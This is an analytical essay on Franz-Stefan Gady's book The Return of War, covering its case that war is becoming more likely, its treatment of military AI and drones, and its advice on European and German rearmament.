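# Franz-Stefan Gady's The Return of War: its argument, its view of military AI and its reception

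## The book and its case that war has become more likely

*The Return of War* (2024) is a book by the Austrian military analyst Franz-Stefan Gady about why wars start, how armed forces fight them and what Europe would need to prevent one. Gady wrote it in German, as *Die Rückkehr des Krieges*. The title refers mainly to the return of war as an idea. Gady argues that Europeans have to think about war again if they want to prevent it.

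Gady advises European and American armed forces on structural reform and the future of large-scale warfare, and has done field research in Afghanistan, Iraq and Ukraine. The organisers of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis, the German non-fiction prize that nominated the book, say he is also a reserve officer who has worked alongside Ukrainian troops, the Afghan army and Kurdish militias.

Bastei Lübbe published the 368-page hardcover under its Quadriga imprint on 25 October 2024. A 416-page paperback followed on 30 March 2026, which the bookseller jpc lists as updated without specifying the changes. A sample English translation of the introduction carries the subtitle *Why We Must Learn to Deal With War Again*. Bastei Lübbe's page for *The Return of War* lists one foreign rights sale, for an Arabic edition in Egypt. The London publisher Hurst brought out a different Gady book in English, *How the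 United States Would Fight China*, in September 2025.

### What stays the same in war and what changes

The book has three parts. In part one, which is just under 80 pages long, Gady explains why he thinks a new era of misjudgement has begun. Part two takes up about half the book and covers what Europeans need to relearn about war. In part three, he describes wars that Europe might face and asks how its armed forces, above all Germany's, should prepare. Gady says he has no scholarly ambitions for the book, and he treats air, naval and nuclear warfare only briefly. He focuses on high-intensity land warfare, meaning sustained fighting between large, heavily armed ground forces, which he considers still the most decisive kind of warfare.

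Part two relies on a distinction between the nature of war, which is what is true of every war, and the character of warfare, which is how people fight in a particular time and place. Gady develops this distinction from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* appeared in 1832.

Gady gives the nature of war five elements. War is politics, it is violence, and it is a contest of wills. It is also dialectic, in the sense that each side acts on the other and has to react to it. And it is chance. The character of warfare depends on seven influences, each with its own section in chapter 5:

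- military and strategic culture, a society's shared habits and assumptions about when and how to use force
- doctrine, the official teaching on how to fight
- the structure and design of the armed forces
- geography
- the domains in which the fighting takes place, such as land, sea, air or cyberspace
- resources
- technology

Technology is one of seven influences, and Gady places it only among the changeable aspects of war. Marcel Berni (2025), a lecturer at the Swiss Military Academy who reviewed the book, reports that Gady closes this part by rejecting technological determinism, the belief that new weapons alone decide how wars go. The five constants also help explain why leaders misjudge wars, since clashing wills, mutual adaptation and luck make war hard to forecast.

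### Why governments misjudge

In chapter 1, Gady writes that wars often begin because leaders overrate their own army or underrate the enemy's will to resist. His examples run from the Persians at Marathon in 490 BC to Vladimir Putin in February 2022. Leaders make these mistakes partly because nobody can see an army's quality in peacetime. Gady borrows the phrase "fog of peace" for this from the British historian Michael Howard, and compares a peacetime army to a football team that observers have watched for years in training but never in a match. Exercises and data help a little, but it isn't clear how soldiers will behave under shellfire, whether the population will hold firm or what the allies will do until the fighting starts.

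Gady argues that leaders also fail to see a war as their opponent sees it. He mainly disputes the belief that nobody starts a war that does not pay. The British journalist Norman Angell argued in 1909, five years before the First World War began, that the economic damage of a European war made one practically impossible for rational people. Gady accepts that war is economically damaging, and cites estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cost China almost 9 per cent of its output and a wider war about 17 per cent, while the world economy would shrink by up to a tenth. But he thinks rulers may go to war regardless. In January 2022 many of the Austrian and German business people he spoke to felt safe because Russia depended so heavily on selling oil and gas to Europe. That month the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, warned Moscow that an attack on Ukraine would have grave economic consequences,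 but Russia still invaded.

Gady explains what moves rulers by drawing on Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, who named fear, honour and interest as motives. Gady thinks it matters that interest comes last, because people feel fear and honour but can only calculate an interest. He concludes that individuals, not states, decide on war, and that they usually do so from emotion. He considers hubris the most dangerous emotion, and describes it as an extreme overestimation of oneself that feeds on arrogance or wounded pride. The order of the three words is weak support for such a broad conclusion. The motives also come from a speech in which Athenian envoys defend their empire, so they bear only indirectly on the outbreak of the war.

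The historical cases carry more weight, though Gady includes some that count against his argument. Egypt's president Anwar Sadat went to war in 1973 to regain the Sinai peninsula, a plain interest of state, and Egypt got it back. When Frederick II of Prussia seized Silesia in 1740, his personal ambition matched his kingdom's interest. In other cases, such motives conflicted with the state's interest. Gady names slavery, and Southern fear of what abolition would bring, as the main causes of the American Civil War, but he adds a cult of chivalry that led young Southerners to believe each could beat several Northerners. Putin, as Gady reads him, wants to enlarge Russia as the tsars did, although more than a million people had left the country by the end of 2023 and its economy was already short of workers. Motives like these do the most damage where nobody can restrain the ruler, and the West's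 likely opponents are nearly all autocracies.

According to Gady, European politicians had lost sight of this because they avoided talking about war. Debates on the subject began and ended with "never again", and some people privately feared that discussing war would make it more likely. He calls the result a collective amnesia about why wars happen.

### The limits of American protection

Gady argues that American nuclear and conventional arms kept the peace in Europe after 1945 and protected Europeans while they built the European Union. He thinks Europe can no longer rely on that protection. The United States cannot sustain a war against China and Russia at once, so a crisis with either gives the other an opportunity. Americans also no longer agree on their country's role in the world, and Gady suggests that 300,000 swing voters may now have more influence on NATO's future than all of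 Europe's political leaders. He gives more weight to the limits of American military capacity, which would constrain even a president committed to Europe.

Events have mostly supported Gady's political argument. The book appeared less than two weeks before Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024. The following year SWP (2025), a Berlin foreign and security policy research institute, described Trump as having sided with Russia, the aggressor. Klaus von Dohnanyi, a former mayor of Hamburg, wrote in the March 2025 preface to *Nationale Interessen* (2025) that the United States had decided to shift the consequences of the Ukraine war onto the Europeans. But Dohnanyi draws a different lesson from this than Gady does, and opens his preface with Moshe Dayan's advice that whoever wants peace should talk to enemies rather than friends.

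Gady has since made the argument about capacity at greater length in the book that Hurst published. He expects a war over Taiwan to become a long struggle of attrition for which American society, forces and industry are ill-prepared. If one such war would overstretch the country, fighting a second at the same time looks hopeless. But Gady is repeating his own judgement, so the book adds detail more than independent support.

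Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist at Princeton, rejects the view that the West is weak. He told Gregor Schwung of the newspaper *Die Welt* that Western countries were doing exactly as much in Ukraine as their interests warranted. If he is right, their limited help reflects a choice and is poor evidence of decline. This is a fair answer to general claims of Western weakness, but it does not resolve the two-front problem, which concerns how many ships, missiles and factories the United States has, however it chooses to use them.

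### Do more misjudgements mean more wars?

Misjudgement alone cannot explain why there should be more wars now if leaders have been misjudging wars since Marathon. Gady names three changes that have made war more likely: decision-makers no longer understand why wars happen, new technology encourages the illusion of quick and nearly bloodless victory, and American power deters less than it used to.

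The lost understanding is hard to accept as a direct cause. Scholz misread Putin but did not start the war. A government that fails to see an attack coming raises the risk indirectly, by neglecting defences that might have deterred the attacker. Gady would probably agree, since much of his book is about those defences. This means the danger lies in Europe's weakness, and the lost understanding is one reason for that weakness.

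The change in America's position is a better candidate, though Gady treats two mechanisms as one. An unpredictable Washington may lead Beijing or Moscow to guess wrongly about whether the United States would fight, which is misjudgement in the book's sense. But if the United States cannot fight on two continents, a ruler who strikes while it is busy elsewhere has judged correctly, and war becomes more likely because the opportunity has improved. Berni summarises Gady's forecast for the second quarter of this century as an age of miscalculation, but in some of the wars Gady fears, the attacker would miscalculate very little.

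Chapter 1 cannot establish how much the risk of war has risen. Its main cases are wars that broke out. To show that proud or frightened rulers make war more likely, a study would also have to examine crises in which such rulers held back, and to show a trend it would have to count wars over time. Gady also doesn't give a probability or time period for his claim in that chapter.

Other German analysts have been more specific about timing. The historian Sönke Neitzel suggested on television in February 2025 that the coming summer might be the last in peace, and the journal *Einsichten + Perspektiven* (2025) later discussed the remark with him. In *Den nächsten Krieg verhindern*, Torben Schütz looks at Russia's means and estimates that Moscow might need only six to ten years to rebuild its forces once intense fighting in Ukraine ends. Planners can use such an estimate, and events can prove it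 wrong. Gady argues that war is becoming more likely but does not say how quickly. His claim is plausible, mainly because of his argument about the United States and much less because of the historical cases.

### Deterrence and the quarrel with pacifism

Gady concludes that credible force, combined with diplomacy, lowers the risk of war. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose too much. He wants governments to keep adjusting the balance between arming and talking as circumstances change, and he wants German-speaking Europe to develop a strategic culture that counts military force among its options. Schütz reaches much the same conclusion without any theory of what rulers feel. He argues that NATO cannot reliably influence whether Russia wants another war or arms for one, so it should work on the one thing it controls, its own ability to deter and defend.

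At seventeen, Gady was already arguing with his father about pacifism. His father, born in 1937, had lived through the end of the Second World War as a child in southern Austria and held that any solution was better than war. Gady answered with a line from Churchill, that slavery and dishonour were worse. Two older men whom he called uncle, both Luftwaffe veterans, separately told him that this was nonsense.

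Gady keeps some of that respect in the book, where he calls pacifism a noble ideal and says that he loves Reinhard Mey's anti-war song about refusing to give up his sons. But he attacks a "passive, parasitic pacifism" in German-speaking Europe, whose adherents quietly expect others to do the fighting while denying that armed forces need to be ready. This charge of free-riding fits people who count on NATO's protection and object to contributing to it, but not a critic who has another plan for keeping the peace.

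Fabian Scheidler, whose book *Friedenstüchtig* calls for a return to diplomacy, told the left-wing daily *junge Welt* that "common security", the concept of the Social Democrats Willy Brandt and Egon Bahr, was decisive for the peaceful end of the Cold War. He said almost all parties have since abandoned it for confrontation. Gady describes the same tradition, West Germany's policy of change through rapprochement and later through trade, as an illusion that left Europe's politicians badly placed to deal with Putin. The two men are partly explaining different things, since American arms may explain why Europe had four decades without open war, while diplomacy may explain how the confrontation ended. Brandt also negotiated as the leader of a NATO country under American protection, which fits Gady's mixture of arms and dialogue.

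Another objection is that rearmament is itself warmongering, or at least sets off an arms race, because the other side feels threatened and arms in turn. Gady replies that escalation follows only when defence policy loses touch with diplomacy or starts to dictate it, as in the German Empire before 1914. He says Europe is nowhere near that. Its forces are so limited that for some time it will "merely be catching up".

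It was easier to describe European rearmament as catching up in 2024. In its description of *Germany Rearmed*, a 2026 book by Liana Fix, Hurst calls German rearmament "of historic proportions". Both descriptions can be true, since a very large build-up can start from a very low base. But an arms race depends on how the rival sees the build-up, and Moscow has no reason to adopt a European view of what counts as catching up. Gady's answer addresses this problem through its call for dialogue, but his introduction doesn't specify what that dialogue would cover.

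Gady's own first chapter contains the most difficult cases for deterrence, leaders who understood the odds and were not stopped by the prospect of terrible losses. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff, called for war before 1914 although he thought the empire would probably lose. Gady writes that Conrad wanted war partly because he hoped to return as a victorious commander and marry a woman who already had a husband. Japan's military leaders attacked the United States in 1941 knowing that defeat was likely. Admiral Yamamoto expected six to twelve months of victories and no success after that.

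American pressure helped bring about Japan's decision to go to war. Embargoes on steel and oil forced its leaders to choose between ending the war in China and seizing raw materials in Southeast Asia, and they feared losing great-power status more than the economic consequences of war. Threats do little to deter a ruler who thinks peace would be worse. But the episode also gives Gady some support, because Tokyo thought the moment was right after France had collapsed, Germany had occupied the Netherlands, and the war had weakened Britain and the Soviet Union. Stronger defences might have removed that opportunity, but only a political settlement could have eased Japan's fear of losing its status. Gady advises close study of the personalities of Xi Jinping, Kim Jong Un and other autocrats. Such study would be most useful if it showed which of them might attack because they see an opportunity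 and which because they feel cornered.

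## What the book says about AI and military innovation

In chapter 2, Gady turns from misjudgement of opponents to misjudgement of technology, which he blames for the illusion that victory can be quick and nearly bloodless. Leaders who would refuse a long war may agree to one they expect to be short.

Gady finds two beliefs behind the West's faith in technical solutions, and he calls both great errors. The first is that new technology will make the wars Western countries start shorter and less deadly, a belief that tempts governments to attack. The second is that technology protects these countries from surprise attack, which tempts governments to relax their guard.

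The chapter covers seven topics in 34 pages. Bastei Lübbe's free sample ends on the page before the chapter, so it lists those topics only as headings. Gady has developed some of the same ideas in his later work on a war over Taiwan, and other writers have studied the rest, but none of that work proves what he wrote under a particular heading.

### Wonder weapons and AI in warfare

The chapter begins with wonder weapons, which people expect to decide a war on their own, and with what Gady calls the cult of technology. One of his clearest illustrations is in *Is the U.S. Ready for War With China?* (2025), an article adapted from his separate book on that subject. He imagines a war over Taiwan that goes as the Pentagon hopes. In the opening strikes alone, American forces aim more than 33,000 precision-guided munitions at over 8,500 locations. Cyberattacks paralyse the Chinese leadership, Beijing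 must retreat or face defeat, and few Americans die.

The imagined victory depends on American forces finding the right targets and on China giving up once it has lost them. If China fights on, as Gady expects, the United States will already have used almost four munitions on each location and will need factories that can replace those munitions.

People have long had exaggerated hopes for weapons, though a weapon can fall short of those hopes and still change a great deal. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) gives as an example the expectation that nuclear weapons would end major wars between the states that own them. This is a poor example, because nuclear powers have so far avoided such a war, and Gady himself credits American nuclear arms with keeping the peace in Europe.

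The book then spends about seven pages on AI in warfare. Bastei Lübbe summarises its general position as being that humans will always be central to waging war, whatever the technology. Chapter 1 gives a small example of this dependence on people. Tens of thousands of IT specialists left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Gady thinks their departure will hurt armed forces that plan to rely heavily on computer-assisted warfare.

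The review *AI, Automation, and War* discusses a book in which Anthony King makes a similar case. King expects AI to process data on an unprecedented scale and to speed up planning, cyber operations and the search for targets, but not to replace the human mind in strategic leadership. If he is right, people will still decide whether to start a war, which is the decision that worries Gady most, and they can misread a situation just as easily with faster and more detailed information.

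### Gaza as a test of both beliefs

Gady gives about six pages to Gaza and the cult of technology. The war in Gaza bears on both beliefs he rejects. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters surprised Israel and broke through a border it guarded with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. The war that followed was long and killed tens of thousands of people.

AI helped Israel choose targets in that war. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people for air strikes. *Gaza is a Window into the Future of War* (2024), an episode of the podcast *Machines Like Us*, cites the magazine's report that the margin of error was sometimes as high as 10 per cent. At that rate, a system that marks 1,000 people as fighters is wrong about 100 of them. A precision weapon cannot correct such a mistake, because it hits whatever its operator aims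 at. Choosing targets faster also produces more errors, even when the error rate stays the same.

Chris Hables Gray argues in *AI, Sacred Violence, and War* (2025) that Israel's innovation policies have not led to victory, and accuses Israel of a wide range of war crimes. His claim about victory fits Gady's thesis, but it gives little indication of how much of the failure was due to technology, since an army can also fail because its government has set an aim that force cannot achieve.

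Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that AI-assisted targeting can also harm the Western alliance politically, by damaging the moral legitimacy from which it has drawn strength for eighty years. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A strike can therefore succeed militarily and still leave the attacker worse off. Gady takes a similar approach to weapons. He says in his introduction that he studies the impact and not the launch, and that when he analyses a weapon he must remember that its purpose is usually to kill or wound young, healthy people.

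### Complexity, and two ways of drawing conclusions

Gady's fourth topic is the danger of complexity. *1+1 ≠ 2*, a paper on NATO forces and the war in Ukraine, calls one version of this danger "digital friction". This is the strain on a force that relies too heavily on networks in a war that remains unpredictable and largely analogue. A connected force can find and hit targets quickly while its network works. When the enemy jams the network, the force may lose its maps, targeting data and contact with headquarters at once, and soldiers who have rarely trained without them have to improvise.

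Autonomous drones face the same problem. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the most capable AI models will probably need computing power from outside the drone. This requires a data link, which the enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models can run on the drone itself but can do less. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two approaches.

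The fifth topic, inductive versus abductive logic, gets only about a page in the book. Induction generalises from past cases, while abduction starts with a surprising observation and looks for the best explanation. The computer scientist Erik Larson argued in 2021 that AI systems relied on induction and that nobody knew how to program abduction. It is unclear from the heading whether Gady goes as far as Larson.

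The Arab-Israeli war of 1973, which Gady uses in chapter 1 for a different purpose, shows why the distinction matters to soldiers. Egypt had repeatedly massed troops at the Suez Canal that year without attacking, so Israeli intelligence inferred by induction that the October build-up was another exercise. Then the Soviet Union suddenly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. A coming war could explain the evacuation more easily than an exercise could. Human analysts discounted this warning, so the weakness is not peculiar to machines. But an enemy who knows that a system learns from past cases can stage harmless ones to mislead it.

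A general claim that AI cannot come up with new ideas would be hard to defend after 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate answers to hard questions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

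It is less certain that this ability carries over to war. A computer can check a mathematician's proof, but a commander often has to act on an explanation before knowing whether it is right, and the enemy may have planted the evidence for it. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) warn that armed forces increasingly fight a one-dimensional digital representation of their enemy. If that representation is inaccurate, a system can reason perfectly from it and still be wrong about the enemy.

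The difficulty varies with the task. Drone crews in Ukraine make thousands of attacks and usually see within minutes whether they have hit anything, so developers have plenty of data and can correct errors quickly. Developers of systems to warn of surprise attacks have neither advantage, because such attacks are rare, differ from one another, and follow a period that the attacker works hard to make look normal. AI may therefore become very good at finding tanks long before anyone has reason to trust its assessment of whether a ruler intends to use them. Human analysts have the same shortage of evidence, though, and AI that produced an explanation they had overlooked would still help them.

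### AI in nuclear and information war

Gady's sixth topic is the danger of AI in nuclear war. His later argument about escalation concerns information technology more broadly. American plans for a war with China depend on information superiority, which means knowing more than the enemy and stopping the enemy from seeing and communicating. According to a summary of his interview for Intelligence Squared's *How Will the US Fight China?* (2025), Gady said that failing to gain this superiority could speed up escalation towards nuclear war.

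Attacks on command networks are also risky because a government that is losing contact with its forces may not know whether the attacker wants to disable its nuclear weapons too, and may feel it has to use them or lose them. Both dangers exist without AI, but software that finds targets faster would make them worse by leaving leaders less time to find out what is happening.

Gady wants Europe to build up its forces to prevent war, but others who worry about AI and nuclear weapons draw a different political conclusion. IMI (2026), a German group that campaigns against militarisation, reviewed a book by Karl Hans Bläsius on AI and war and found that he warns less about AI itself than about the current arms build-up and the escalation that may follow. Under both positions, the practical problem is still how to give leaders enough time to recognise a false alarm.

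The chapter ends with AI in information war. The British army veteran Wilf Owen dismisses information war in general as "political opinions mostly consumed on a small screen in a café" and distinguishes it from warfare, which is about killing and breaking the enemy's will. Gady's description of war gives some reason to take information war more seriously. If war is political and a contest of wills, propaganda that turns a population against its government's war can affect the outcome, even though it destroys nothing. This does not show how much AI adds to older kinds of propaganda.

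### Why a new weapon is not enough

Part two of the book covers military innovation more fully, with about twenty pages on technology alone. Because technology is only one of the seven influences on warfare, the effect of a new weapon depends on the other six. An army needs a doctrine for using the weapon, units that fit the doctrine and enough supplies to keep the weapon in action. Berni reports that Gady wants forces to arm themselves comprehensively and buy complementary weapons, and that the book explains why forces have to synchronise their operations on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere.

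Later studies of military AI reach similar conclusions. Werner's study of AI in the German armed forces, *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?* (2026), groups its recommendations under military systems, operational innovation and organisational adaptation, so equipment is only one part of the programme. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) uses the case of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants. King also argues that investment in AI requires a radical reorganisation of armed forces, which have begun to bring civilian technologists into their command centres.

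Gady applies similar reasoning to Taiwan. According to the Intelligence Squared summary, he thinks the United States should focus less on strikes deep behind the front and more on the close fight in the Taiwan Strait, with weapons such as smart mines. Mines would still be useful if the deep strikes failed, because they don't need a working satellite link or a perfect picture of the enemy's headquarters.

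### Drones, artillery and infantry in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use drones and older weapons to complement each other. When a reconnaissance drone finds Russian soldiers moving towards a trench, its operator sends their position to a gun crew, whose shelling forces them to scatter or take cover. Pilots then attack the remaining vehicles and soldiers with small drones, which they steer through a camera on the nose. Infantry in the trench stop those who still get through. The gun crew would be less accurate without the reconnaissance drone, but they can keep firing when fog or jamming grounds it. Neither guns nor drones can occupy a trench, which takes infantry.

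AI has improved one part of this combination. David Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's *War Room*, puts the hit rate of camera-guided attack drones at 30 to 50 per cent without AI and about 80 per cent with it. At those rates, AI would help a force short of drones or trained pilots as much as having 1.6 to 2.7 times as many of them. Kirichenko adds that people remain crucial in logistics and in the final decision to strike.

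Gady's own observations from Ukraine are mostly about the people under fire. Several Ukrainian soldiers told him that many foreign volunteers ran away in March 2022 at the first explosion of Russian artillery. He says he understands the volunteers all too well, having come under fire from heavy 152-millimetre shells himself in 2023. These anecdotes cannot show how much each weapon contributes, but they help explain why he doubts that equipment decides a battle by itself, since even good equipment is useless in a trench once the defenders have fled.

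### Have drones changed warfare fundamentally?

The most systematic evidence for continuity comes from Ben Connable's *Ground Combat* (2025), which compares 468 battles fought between 1942 and 2022 by recording the same features for each. All were combined-arms battles, in which different kinds of forces fight together, and each involved at least two platoons, or several dozen soldiers. Connable found that infantry, artillery, armour and air support had remained dominant, while drones and precision weapons had changed tactics only marginally. New Books Network's page on *Ground Combat* describes the change since the Second World War as modest and evolutionary.

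Connable supports Gady's distrust of wonder weapons. But according to Justin Lynch's (2025) review for the US Army War College, Connable also thinks people who dismiss technological change are as selective with history as those who exaggerate it.

Lynch accepts much of the book's criticism of military forecasting but finds its claim of continuity less convincing. The data leave out the First World War and the mass use of cheap, expendable drones in Ukraine in 2023. Armies already had tanks, aircraft and modern artillery by 1942, so the study starts after one major change in land warfare and stops just before what may be another. The cases also seem unevenly spread over time. A review for the Modern War Institute at West Point counts 423 modern cases from 2003 to 2022. If these are among the study's 468 battles, only 45 cover the previous six decades, too few for a strong comparison.

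Owen uses the history of the drone to argue for continuity. In a review of his *Euclid's Army* for the Modern War Institute, Gil Barndollar lists the precedents. Unmanned aircraft date from the First World War, operators have been able to pass targets to a gun or launcher for more than forty years, and Israel equipped all its infantry units with drone sections nearly twenty years ago. Owen thinks the real change is the lower price, which has given poorer forces a kind of air force. He blames the static front in Ukraine on both sides' failure to control the air and the electromagnetic spectrum, and on shortcomings in training and equipment.

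But the age of the technology is weak evidence against a revolution. Machine guns were thirty years old in 1914, and they changed warfare once armies had enough of them. A sharp fall in price can also change warfare. Tsiporah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the mass use of cheap, disposable and networked weapons the defining feature of the war in Ukraine.

The casualty figures are the strongest evidence for fundamental change. According to Kirichenko, drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine. If that is roughly right, drones went from marginal in Connable's data to the main cause of casualties within three years of his last case. Drones have also made long-range attack possible without control of the air. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2025) cites the Ukrainian operation of June 2025, in which agents smuggled drones into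 Russia and launched them from trucks against distant airbases.

Autonomy may make current wars differ more from earlier ones. *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine's Drone Campaign* (Kasapoğlu, July 2026) describes a shift from drone warfare to AI-supported battle networks. *Technological Sophistication of Drones and Required Interoperability* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is increasing the use and impact of drones and the speed of change. Faster change is a particular problem for armed forces that take years to buy equipment, because a drone may be out of date before it reaches the troops.

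This evidence is strong enough to reject the view that drones have had only a marginal effect on land warfare in Ukraine. It counts much less against Gady's view, because he expects the character of warfare to change and denies only that technology alone determines it. His position could become too easy to defend if he treated every surprise as another change of character. But his claim that technology will not bring quick and nearly bloodless victory can be tested. An army with weaker infantry, artillery and logistics would cast doubt on it by using autonomous drones to defeat a comparable opponent within weeks and with few losses. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had done anything like this in more than four years of fighting up to July 2026.

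## What the book says about the readiness of European forces

If new weapons don't make wars short, armed forces have to be ready for long ones, and in part three Gady asks whether Europe's are. According to Berni's review, he concluded from the military inventories of the time that Europe could credibly deter Russia only to a limited degree. Berni doesn't give the numbers of tanks, guns or shells behind this conclusion. Gady writes in his introduction that even as Europe catches up, its ability to deter will remain modest.

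Inventories can support such a judgement because an army cannot fire shells it does not have. They are little guide to how well soldiers would fight, which Gady thinks nobody can know in peacetime. The judgement also depends on whose forces one counts. When the historian Timothy Garton Ash asks in *Germany as Europe's Leading Military Power* whether Europe can deter Russia on its own, he includes Ukraine's forces because its army is the continent's largest and most battle-hardened.

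Gady covers nuclear warfare only briefly, so his finding applies mainly to conventional forces. France and Britain also have nuclear weapons, which might deter Russia from a major war but not from a small land grab, if Russia doubted that either country would risk its own cities over a few villages.

### Why endurance comes first

Gady's highest priority for the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, is endurance (*Durchhaltefähigkeit*), the ability to keep fighting after heavy losses, which depends on reserves, ammunition and replacements. Berni reports that Gady's reason is the threat of an American withdrawal from continental Europe. When European governments could count on large American reinforcements, their armies mainly had to hold out until the Americans arrived. Without those reinforcements, Europeans also have to plan for the months of fighting that follow.

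As an invented example, suppose an army has 300,000 artillery shells and fires 10,000 a day. Without new deliveries, it runs out after 30 days. If factories deliver 3,000 shells a day, the same guns can keep firing for about 43 days, and at 6,000 a day they can fire for 75. An opponent who can estimate these figures knows roughly how long to hold on, so large stocks and high production can help deter an attack as well as fight one. Gady's own work includes estimates of this kind, such as how many BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicles Russia can build in a year.

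In Chapter 1, Gady writes that it is difficult or impossible to predict in peacetime how long a war will last. This is another argument for endurance, although he does not present it as one. A government that buys ammunition for three weeks of fighting is relying on such a prediction.

Stockpiling for a long war leaves less money for other needs, such as aircraft. It also makes less sense for drones than for artillery shells, which keep for many years. A drone can be out of date within months, so a factory that can quickly expand drone production is more useful than a full warehouse.

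### Germany's role and the advice to the Bundeswehr

Gady spends 24 pages on Germany's role and writes in the introduction that the country could become Europe's leading military power. In *Germany rearms* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House sees similar potential in the country's size, its ability to borrow and spend, and its central place in the European economy. It considers the main difficulty almost psychological, because restraint in the use of force has shaped German political culture. Gady's call for a new strategic culture addresses the same difficulty.

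Berni lists what Gady wants for the Bundeswehr and presents most of it as a means to endurance. The problem behind each measure follows from that aim:

- More personnel would give units trained replacements for the soldiers they lose. A small army uses these up quickly.
- More money would pay for ammunition, spare parts and extra vehicles, which look wasteful in peacetime and are therefore easy to cut.
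- Reserves, which Gady wants Germany to build up deliberately, would allow the army to replace its losses. Reservists could also guard ports and railways while active troops move east.
- Exercises in large formations and in defence would prepare officers to move, supply and coordinate thousands of soldiers under attack. Missions abroad with small contingents give them little practice in this.

The last recommendation is hard to reconcile with chapter 1, where Gady insists that no exercise comes close to real war. One of his instructors in the Austrian army, known as Ranger Gustl, remarked drily after a close-combat lesson that fifty years of peace would ruin any army. But exercises can reveal simpler failures, such as a bridge too weak for tanks or a brigade whose fuel arrives a day late. Gady has long been interested in problems on this scale. He describes himself as a poor soldier who,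 at nineteen, puzzled over how a mechanised brigade could counterattack without control of the air when he should have been learning to lead a small reconnaissance unit.

Gady also wants continental Europe to reconsider its basic consensus on security. A strong Germany would make that harder in one respect. Garton Ash warns that Europe must avoid a return of acute tensions over how military power is distributed among its countries, which he calls both the normality and the curse of its past. A German army large enough to reassure Poland about Russia could worry Poland under a different German government. This is a reason to tie German forces closely to those of their neighbours, but a weak reason to keep them small while Russia is the nearer danger.

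### The wars Gady expects

Chapter 7 begins with three pages on "new cabinet wars". Berni mentions the term but doesn't give Gady's definition. Historians use "cabinet wars" for seventeenth- and eighteenth-century conflicts in which monarchs and their ministers sent professional armies to make limited gains, such as a province, without mobilising the whole population. Frederick II began one by seizing Silesia. Egypt's attack in 1973, which Gady describes as a limited operation, had a similarly restricted aim.

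A Russian seizure of one Baltic border town, followed immediately by an offer of talks, would fit the traditional meaning. Troops already in place would help more against such an attack than endurance would, because Russia would try to finish before NATO had agreed on a response. Endurance would still matter afterwards, because Russia would be more likely to keep the town if it believed NATO could not sustain a campaign to retake it.

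The rest of the chapter, about 23 pages, covers a NATO war against Russia, though the heading also mentions China in brackets. Chapter 6 also has a short section on planning for a war on two fronts. Wars in Europe and Asia would both draw on American capacity, which Gady considers too small for both at once.

A war over Taiwan would be fought mainly at sea and in the air, so it would draw few American tanks away from Europe but many of the aircraft, air-defence missiles, long-range weapons, transport planes and reconnaissance systems that European armies have relied on the United States to provide. The precision munitions used in the opening strikes on China that Gady imagines would not be available to defend Poland. Europe could therefore lose much of its American support without the United States breaking any promise. Gady also expects conflicts to become more frequent and harder to end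 as America declines as the world's policeman, which is another argument for forces that can sustain a long war.

In his closing chapter, Gady calls the war in Ukraine a litmus test for the whole Western community of values. He is optimistic that "post-heroic" societies, which no longer see sacrifice in battle as an ideal, can unite to defend their common interests. Berni quotes his main example, that in 2021 hardly anyone would have expected German tanks, supplied directly by the German government, to lead a Ukrainian offensive against Russian troops two years later.

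The example shows how quickly a government can drop a taboo. It is weaker evidence that Germans would accept heavy losses of their own, because Ukrainians crewed the tanks. The offensive also failed to break through, partly because Ukraine lacked the equipment and ammunition to sustain it at full strength. Ukraine's conduct since 2022 is better evidence for Gady's view. Many outsiders expected the country to collapse within days, but its people fought on for years. However, they were defending their homes, while Germans might have to fight for another country.

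### What Europe has done since 2024

Governments have acted most clearly on defence spending. Germany created a €100 billion special fund for the Bundeswehr in 2022, before the book appeared. In March 2025 the European Commission presented a plan to raise EU defence spending by €800 billion over four years, a figure that the British economic historian Robert Skidelsky gives in *The False Premise of European Rearmament*, an essay against the policy. Later that year NATO members agreed to work towards spending 5 per cent of their economic output on defence and related security, about double the previous average.

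Germany's defence budget is growing fast. Garton Ash wrote in May 2026, in *Germany's military power is on the rise*, that it would equal those of France and Britain combined the following year. The government's declared goal is the strongest conventional army in Europe. Part of the French and British budgets goes to nuclear weapons, so Germany's lead over each country will be larger in conventional spending than in total spending. Gady's idea of Germany as a leading military power has moved from a possibility to official policy in less than two years.

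Recruitment is slower. A July 2026 photo caption in Tarik Cyril Amar's *The New German Militarism* puts the Bundeswehr at around 185,000 soldiers, with a target of 260,000 by 2035. Reaching that target would require a net gain of more than 8,000 soldiers a year. The Bundeswehr has been advertising on billboards and covering whole trains in Berlin with recruitment posters.

Germany now has a revised reserve strategy, part of a larger set of plans that includes a schedule for personnel growth and a capability profile combining NATO's targets for Germany with national ones. *Reading Germany's Rearmament* (2026), published by FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, regards these plans as the latest and steepest step in a longer development. Other observers see a real break in a country that had avoided such a military strategy for 70 years. A reserve strategy adds to endurance only once reservists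 have units, equipment and regular training. The FPRI paper likewise argues that Germany's ambition to lead depends on whether anyone can hold it to these commitments.

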